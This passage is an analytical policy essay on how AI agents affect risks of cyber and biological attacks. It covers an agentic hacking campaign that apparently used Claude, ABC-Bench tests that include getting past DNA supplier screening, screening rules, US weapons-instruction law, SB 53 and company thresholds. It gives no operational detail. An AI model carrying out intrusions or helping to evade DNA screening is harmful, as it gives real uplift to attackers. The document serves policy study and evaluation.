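Most of the older tools, however, left the user to decide what to do next. A scanner may list 200 services running on a network and then stop. A beginner has to work out which of them matter, which tool to try on each, and why the tool failed. According to Anthropic, Claude read the scanner's output, chose the next tool and corrected its approach. Of the stages in the boiler repair, ready-made tools carried out the procedure but left selecting, adapting and correcting to the user, and an agent can do those as well.

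Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups can now potentially mount attacks of this kind. GTG-1002 is weak evidence for that, because a well-resourced group did the difficult part, building the framework, before Claude started. But a framework is software, so people can copy it. Klein said that once this one existed, the operator entered a target and clicked a button. If somebody sold a good framework, buyers could skip the stage that took GTG-1002 the most human work. The market would then resemble the one for older tools, where one skilled programmer can serve thousands of unskilled users.

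A trial could answer Easterly's question, at least for novices, by measuring how much the agent adds. Researchers could give one group of novices the standard tools and a simulated network, give another group the same setup plus an agent, and compare how far each group gets.

Software also suits agents because retrying a failed step takes little time or material. Suppose an intrusion takes 30 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. It completes all 30 in about 21% of attempts (0.95³⁰). If it notices every failure and can retry each failed step once, its success rate per step rises to 99.75% and its chance of completing all 30 to about 93%. A second try on a network may take seconds, though it might also set off an alarm. In a biology laboratory, it may take a week and use up materials that someone has to reorder.

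### What ABC-Bench tested

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from SecureBio, measured how well AI agents handle laboratory tasks that a computer can do or direct. The team gave eight models the software tools for three tasks and ran each model ten times per task. One task was to design short pieces of DNA that would join into a longer sequence. Another was to program a robot that moves small amounts of liquid between containers to join the pieces. The third was to get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.

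For comparison, biologists with doctorates or equivalent industry experience attempted the same tasks without AI. They had up to five hours and received $200 for each task, and they spent 175 hours in total. The scores run from 0 to 1 and include partial credit, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine in ten designs would work.

| Task | Experts' average | Models' averages | Models with a score |
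|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces | 0.33 (12 people) | 0.70 to 1.00 | 8 |
| Supplier checks | 0.22 (13 people) | 0.39 to 0.78 | 4 |
| Programming the robot | 0.20 (9 people) | 0.51 to 1.00 | 8 |

Only four models have a score on supplier checks because three others refused every attempt and another refused more than 90% of them. Liu and colleagues left refusals out of the averages, so the table shows what the models could do when they answered, which isn't always what an ordinary user would get.

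Liu and colleagues report that all the models beat the median expert on all three tasks, which can only be true of the models that answered. Beating the median expert was also less of an achievement than it sounds. On the DNA design task, the model ranks and average scores they report imply that seven of the 12 experts scored zero or close to it, while the other five scored about 0.75 or more. The median expert had apparently produced almost nothing usable, so any model with a partly correct answer would have scored higher. The weakest model, at 0.70, beat only those seven experts.

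The seven qualified biologists more likely struggled because they had to submit computer code, an explanation Liu and colleagues raise, than because they knew nothing about a routine design problem. All of them had at least two years' experience with Python, but a biologist would normally do this job with a web tool made for it. An expert who understood the biology could end up with nothing because of a programming error.

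The agents' own results are more informative than the comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes on the DNA design task when it didn't refuse, and two other models programmed the robot perfectly in all ten runs. The models did worst on the task about supplier checks, which has no published method. Liu and colleagues take these results as a sign that models apply established methods well but are weaker at inventing new ones.

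### The laboratory check

A program that works in a simulator might fail on a real robot, so Liu and colleagues had o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, program a real one to join DNA using a standard commercial kit. A human assistant sent the model photographs of the robot's work surface and told it what each container held. The model calculated the amounts and wrote the program. When the program wouldn't run, the assistant passed back only the error message, and the model usually fixed the problem on the first attempt. Sequencing confirmed that all three runs produced the correct DNA.

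Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate anywhere above about 30%. Even so, more than four-fifths of the novices in Active Site's trial failed to assemble DNA, with or without AI. The robot's run was much easier in some ways, because the kit came with the right pieces and somebody had already set them out, while many of the novices used the wrong ones. But the robot removed the need for steady hands, at least for this procedure. It also gave the model feedback similar to a computer's error messages, which most biological work doesn't provide.

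Robots may take over more delicate work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that BioMARS, which uses language models to direct a two-armed robot, grows cells about as well as people do by hand. If a robot can do that, the user needs access to the robot instead of the tacit knowledge that comes from months of practice. But a laboratory robot is much harder to get than a chatbot subscription. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI so far helps mainly with digital tasks, and that lone attackers remain limited by their expertise and by the physical work.

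None of these results shows that an agent can obtain materials or equipment. In the ABC-Bench check, the assistant had the kit, the robot and the laboratory before the model wrote any code. Active Site's participants likewise chose from a list of materials that were already in the building. Liu and colleagues say future tests should cover purchasing, including orders to outside laboratories.

### Laboratories for hire

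Someone without a laboratory can pay a company to run experiments. Such a company could in principle supply the equipment and trained staff that an AI agent lacks. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a legitimate example from 2026, in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients for producing a protein. After six rounds, the cost of the ingredients had fallen by about 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram.

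GPT-5 could adjust after failures in this arrangement because the laboratory ran thousands of tests and reported the results. Trying again after a failure is easy in software, and this brings biology a little closer to that. However, people still had to keep the laboratory running, and its owner was a partner in the project.

By contrast, if a stranger made a harmful request, the company would see what they wanted and could refuse or report it. How much this protects against misuse depends on whether anyone checks the request and whether they would recognise the purpose of a single experiment. A firm that accepted orders from software without checking them would remove a barrier unrelated to information. If it checked them properly, an agent would have no advantage over a person filling in the same form.

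### How suppliers check orders for DNA

DNA is the material with the most developed checks. A company that makes DNA to order receives a sequence as text and sends back a physical molecule, which is why Chan and colleagues call this step the bottleneck between digital design and physical work. An agent can design any number of sequences, but it needs one of these companies, or a machine that does the same job, to turn them into DNA.

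In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, describes how suppliers screen orders. The supplier compares each order with known pathogens, toxins and other dangers. If it finds a match, it checks the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many companies follow their industry group's common protocol, but Gammack calls this "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win the business.

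The comparison with known dangers also needs constant updating. The Hindustan Times article reports that in October 2025 researchers found that some proteins redesigned by AI got past suppliers' software in computer tests. The researchers didn't show that the designs would be dangerous, and the software's makers had issued fixes before the study appeared.

Trying again is less useful to an agent when it orders materials than when it works on a network. If each supplier has a 70% chance of flagging a harmful order and the checks are independent, someone who places one order has a 30% chance of avoiding notice, while someone who places three has less than a 3% chance of avoiding notice every time (0.3³). An agent that keeps trying would therefore mostly produce evidence against its user. This safeguard works only if suppliers report what they flag and somebody acts on the reports, because a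 customer whose order is just declined can go elsewhere.

### The US rules of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will require anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, describes the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and wants Congress to go further. Certified suppliers must screen every order above a minimum length, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will set the standards, verify the screening systems and test them with simulated attempts to get past them. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

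The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. An agent connected to one wouldn't have to deal with a supplier's staff. Under the new rules, the machine must not run any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under NIST-approved conditions. The check happens when the DNA is made, and it applies equally to a scientist, a novice following a chatbot and an agent working alone.

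Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. This is a serious threat to a university laboratory, but not to the people Amodei worries about, who don't have grants. The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but NTI notes that they don't have to, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

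*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, describes biosecurity experts' qualified praise for new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he wasn't sure NIST would get the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes suppliers will extend the checks to all their customers, which would make things harder for skilled people acting alone. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said screening is only one of many measures and argued for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether an outbreak was natural or deliberate.

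The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that in June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. The signatories warn that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons may "meaningfully erode". They have an interest in a safeguard that other companies would run and pay for, but Gammack and other suppliers are also asking for binding rules.

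The letter comes close to the advice in *Propaganda or Science* to control materials instead of information. The two sides disagree about how much a chatbot adds to a library. Checking DNA orders can help whichever side is right, but its effectiveness depends on how many suppliers do it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, a funder that also supported ABC-Bench. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

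## How laws and company thresholds treat public information

Checks on DNA orders control a material, so they work the same way wherever the customer learned what to order. Rules about instructions are harder to write because the same page can teach a chemistry student and help someone planning a murder. Courts and Congress in the United States have mostly focused on what the person giving the instructions intended or knew. California's 2025 AI law depends partly on whether the information was already public, while AI companies' own thresholds depend on how much a model helps.

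### A printed murder manual

In 1993 James Perry, a contract killer, murdered three people in Maryland. The year before, he had ordered *Hit Man*, a 130-page manual on contract killing, from the mail-order publisher Paladin Enterprises, and he followed many of its instructions. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. A trial judge dismissed the case on free speech grounds, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), with Judge Luttig writing the opinion.

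Paladin made an unusual concession that helped the families. It agreed, for the purposes of that stage of the case, that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan and carry out murders, and that it had assisted Perry. It had sold about 13,000 copies and knew nothing of his plans. The court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech was not a complete defence, so the families could take their case to trial. The Supreme Court refused to hear Paladin's appeal in April 1998, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Murder By the Book*.

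Luttig distinguished arguing that a crime is justified, which the First Amendment strongly protects, from teaching someone how to commit it. He thought the manual so thorough that it was "as if the instructor were literally present" with the killer. That comes close to describing guided assistance, although a book can't answer questions or notice mistakes. His reasoning depended on Paladin's purpose, not on whether Perry could have found the same techniques elsewhere.

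However, Luttig also wrote that the First Amendment may protect publishers who merely know or can foresee that somebody might misuse what they print. Otherwise, anyone who publishes to a large and varied audience would face an intolerable risk of lawsuits. Even without Paladin's concession, he thought a jury could infer its intent from the book's stated purpose, promotion of murder, marketing to criminals and lack of any genuine lawful use.

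This might describe a model that someone had stripped of its safeguards and advertised to criminals, but none of it describes a general chatbot, which people mostly use for lawful work and whose developer pays for safeguards. The case is therefore a poor precedent for holding a chatbot company liable just because a killer used its product, even if the chatbot gave better advice than the book.

### The federal law on weapons instructions

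The law that followed the Justice Department's study of bomb-making manuals, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), covers explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction. It creates two offences, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. One is based on the instructor's intent, and the other on the instructor's knowledge of what the recipient plans. The first doesn't require a particular recipient, so a post on a public website can qualify.

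Neither offence has an exception for public information. Someone who photocopies a library book for a man he knows is planning a bombing can commit the crime, even though the man could have gone to the library himself.

Congress took years to limit the law's knowledge requirement to a specific recipient. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate's 1995 version covered anyone who "intends or knows" that criminals will use the information. That could have included a publisher with thousands of readers, who might know that at least one of them will use it for a crime. Negotiators removed the proposal from three bills, and the Justice Department recommended changes to protect lawful publishing and teaching. The version that passed in 1999 requires either intent that the information be used for a crime or knowledge that a specific recipient plans to use it that way.

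The law applies to companies as well as individuals. The Congressional Research Service thinks a court might extend it to advice on obtaining ingredients or escaping afterwards. Even if courts did not, it thinks prosecutors could probably charge those who give such advice with conspiracy or aiding and abetting. Much of the help that GAO's investigators got from chatbots was advice of this kind.

Legal tests based on intent and knowledge are hard to apply to chatbots. An author doesn't know the reader, so a court examines what the author meant to achieve by publishing, whereas a tutor knows the student, so a court can examine what the student told him. A chatbot adapts to its user as a tutor does, but the company that runs it usually knows no more about the user than a publisher would. If a user types that he wants to kill his neighbours, it is unclear whether the company "knows" what he intends,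 because the software that processes the message isn't a legal person and perhaps no employee ever reads it.

The company would be in a much weaker position if an employee had read the conversation, understood the threat and left the account open. This gives companies a bad incentive to review fewer conversations so that they know less about their users. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which reduces the incentive but doesn't remove it. Herald Business, summarising *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that no US law requires AI companies to restrict or disclose questions aimed at planning weapons.

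### What California's SB 53 covers

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk", summarise the results when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state. The law doesn't forbid any particular answer from a model, and it applies whatever the developer intended, so it relies on its definition of catastrophic risk to set the limits that intent sets in the older rules.

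To count as catastrophic, a risk must be foreseeable and material. The model must also contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Finally, the incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
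- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the scale of harm and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives, but the law requires both harm on that scale and one of the three kinds of conduct.

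The definition wouldn't cover either of the attacks in GAO's test if a person carried it out by conventional means, however many people died. Ordinary explosives aren't on the list of weapons, and the model would have advised a person rather than acted without oversight. The definition might also exclude the GTG-1002 hacking campaign, because people approved its most important steps.

SB 53 doesn't define "expert-level assistance". The phrase could mean help as good as an expert would give, or help that lets the user do what an expert can do. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, most of the chemical plans made with AI help impressed expert graders without being materially better than plans made with a search engine. That help could count as expert-level if the phrase refers to its quality, but probably not if it refers to the effect on the user.

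The law excludes any risk from information that a model outputs if that information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A foundation model is one trained on broad data for many uses, like the models behind chatbots. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists this exclusion among the changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns. It doesn't explain how similar the public version has to be.

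### A plan made from public facts

Suppose a model helps a novice with a chemical weapon that could kill hundreds of people. It draws on 40 facts, each on a different public web page. The model puts them in order for the novice and, when a step fails, works out why. Nobody has published the order or the corrections.

A fact-by-fact reading lets the developer ignore the risk, because the novice could have looked up all 40 facts. This reading is easy to apply, but it makes the words "in a substantially similar form" almost redundant, because only the content of each fact would matter. It would also exempt much expert assistance, since experts often combine facts that are already published.

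Alternatively, "information" could mean the answer as a whole. The exclusion then wouldn't apply to an ordered plan whose contents are scattered across 40 pages, or to a diagnosis of one person's failed attempt, which has no public counterpart. The phrase "a source" suggests that one source should contain something like the whole answer, but this is weak evidence because courts often read a singular word in a statute to include the plural.

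A more complicated reading distinguishes "assistance" in the definition from "information" in the exclusion. The developer could leave out the risk from public facts but would have to count any risk the model's help adds. If public facts alone would let three attempts in 1,000 succeed and the model raised this to 12, the developer would have to consider whether the additional nine made the risk material. This added risk is close to the marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues want developers to estimate.

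The readings also differ if someone has published a manual with the same facts in the same order.

| Reading of the exclusion | Only the separate facts are public | A public manual has the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Fact by fact | Risk excluded | Risk excluded |
| Answer as a whole | Risk counts | Plan excluded, but corrections count |
| Facts excluded, help counted | Ordering and corrections count | Only corrections count |

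The text allows all three readings, but the fact-by-fact reading fits it least well. However, the developer makes the initial choice and has an interest in the reading that leaves it least to assess. If it chooses wrongly, it may omit a real danger from its published assessment. If that danger later causes mass casualties, the question of which reading applies would also affect whether the developer had to report the incident, normally within 15 days.

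The words "other than a foundation model" mean that a developer can't exclude a risk on the ground that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer, so the baseline is the web without AI. But the text doesn't mention web pages that people have written with AI. If someone posts a chatbot's plan online, the page could count as a public source, and the next developer might then be able to exclude the same plan.

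### Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds

The companies wrote their thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's original approach as a set of "if-then" commitments, under which a model with certain capabilities required stricter protections.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, its stricter set of protections, because it couldn't rule out that the model gave enough help to require them. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers the planning trials in which people with Claude outscored those with only the internet, along with tests by outside experts, questions on virology and attempts to evade DNA screening. The company didn't have to establish that the model was dangerous, whereas a prosecutor using 842(p) has to prove intent or knowledge.

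Anthropic now classifies models by two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and the higher CB-2. The notes in *CB Threat Models* give the wording of CB-1, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes CB-2. This section uses OpenAI's threshold as AI Lab Watch quoted it.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help is for | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | None in the wording; the 2025 trials used the internet |
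| Anthropic CB-2 | Well-resourced teams | New chemical or biological weapons | The work of world-leading specialists |
| OpenAI | "Anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Biological and chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |

Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, and OpenAI's threshold concern similar users. CB-1 applies if a model can "significantly help" them, which implies a comparison with what they could do without it. Anthropic made this comparison explicit in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, judging how much the model would help people who "otherwise lack the ability" to develop such weapons. A novice who couldn't turn public facts into a weapon would still lack that ability, so a model's help with those facts could count toward the threshold.

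OpenAI gets a similar result by using 2021 as a fixed baseline date. Search engines, forums and scientific papers all existed then, but ChatGPT didn't. Facts that were public in 2021 are therefore part of the baseline, while putting them in order for a particular user and correcting that user's mistakes would count as the model's contribution. A fixed date also stops a company from comparing each model only with the previous one. The weakness of this approach is that anything published since 2021 also counts as the model's contribution, even if a search engine would now find it in seconds.

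Neither company's quoted wording has an exemption like SB 53's. According to *CB Threat Models*, Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, because it could give specific, actionable information that saved even experts a lot of time and could combine knowledge from different fields. A model could do both using only public facts. Under the fact-by-fact reading of SB 53, a developer could therefore exclude the risk created by the kind of help that led Anthropic to add safeguards.

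Later models have come closer to CB-2. The *Claude Fable 5* system card places Mythos 5 between CB-1 and CB-2, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same classification.

Anthropic changed its definition of CB-2 shortly before the assessment of Mythos 5. The earlier version described a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert support. Since 26 May 2026, a model has met the definition only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic regards the change as a clarification and says the new version tracks the danger better. Read literally, though, the new wording is harder to meet, because a model could save a team months of work without being able to replace its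 best scientist.

Outsiders can't easily check such a close judgement, though they can use a search engine to check whether a particular fact is public. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines the public evidence for a later decision that a model had not reached CB-2, and highlights how much that decision depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work.

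### Whether to exempt public information

A good practical argument for an exemption is that a developer can look for a published version of an answer in minutes, whereas even a large laboratory trial can leave the effect of AI uncertain. Without an exemption, a cautious company might also treat ordinary chemistry and biology lessons as contributions to catastrophe. Legislators faced a similar problem in 1995, when Senator Orrin Hatch pointed out that many people in the explosives industry legitimately teach others how to make and use explosives.

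An exemption also fits First Amendment protections for truthful information. The Justice Department advised in 1997 that the government generally can't punish people for spreading facts they obtained lawfully, even dangerous ones. SB 53 raises less of a problem here because it requires disclosure and doesn't punish answers. But a state that later used the same definition to ban certain outputs would probably need a similar exemption. Making a chatbot withhold a public web page would also achieve little, because the user could open the page directly.

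The argument for exempting public information is weaker when the model does more than reproduce it. An exemption that considers only whether the facts are public does not account for the effort a model can save, which worries Amodei and GAO. "Publicly accessible" can describe both the top result of a web search and a paragraph in an old thesis that only a specialist would know to look for. A novice might never find the thesis, but a developer could cite it to exclude the risk.

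Publishing evidence that a plan was already public can also be dangerous, because a list of its sources would help people assemble it. SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect public safety, though they must generally describe and justify each redaction and keep the full version for five years. Readers may therefore have to trust the company's claim that the plan was already public in a similar enough form.

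The older rules avoided this problem by requiring intent. A chemistry teacher needs no exemption from 842(p) because she doesn't intend her lessons to be used in a bombing. SB 53 has no intent test, so some exemption is reasonable, but it would be safer to limit it to answers that closely reproduce a public source. Legislators could state that the exemption doesn't cover adapting information to a user, putting it in order or correcting the user's mistakes. Developers would then have to estimate how much this help adds to the risk, which is far more expensive than checking whether the facts are on the web.
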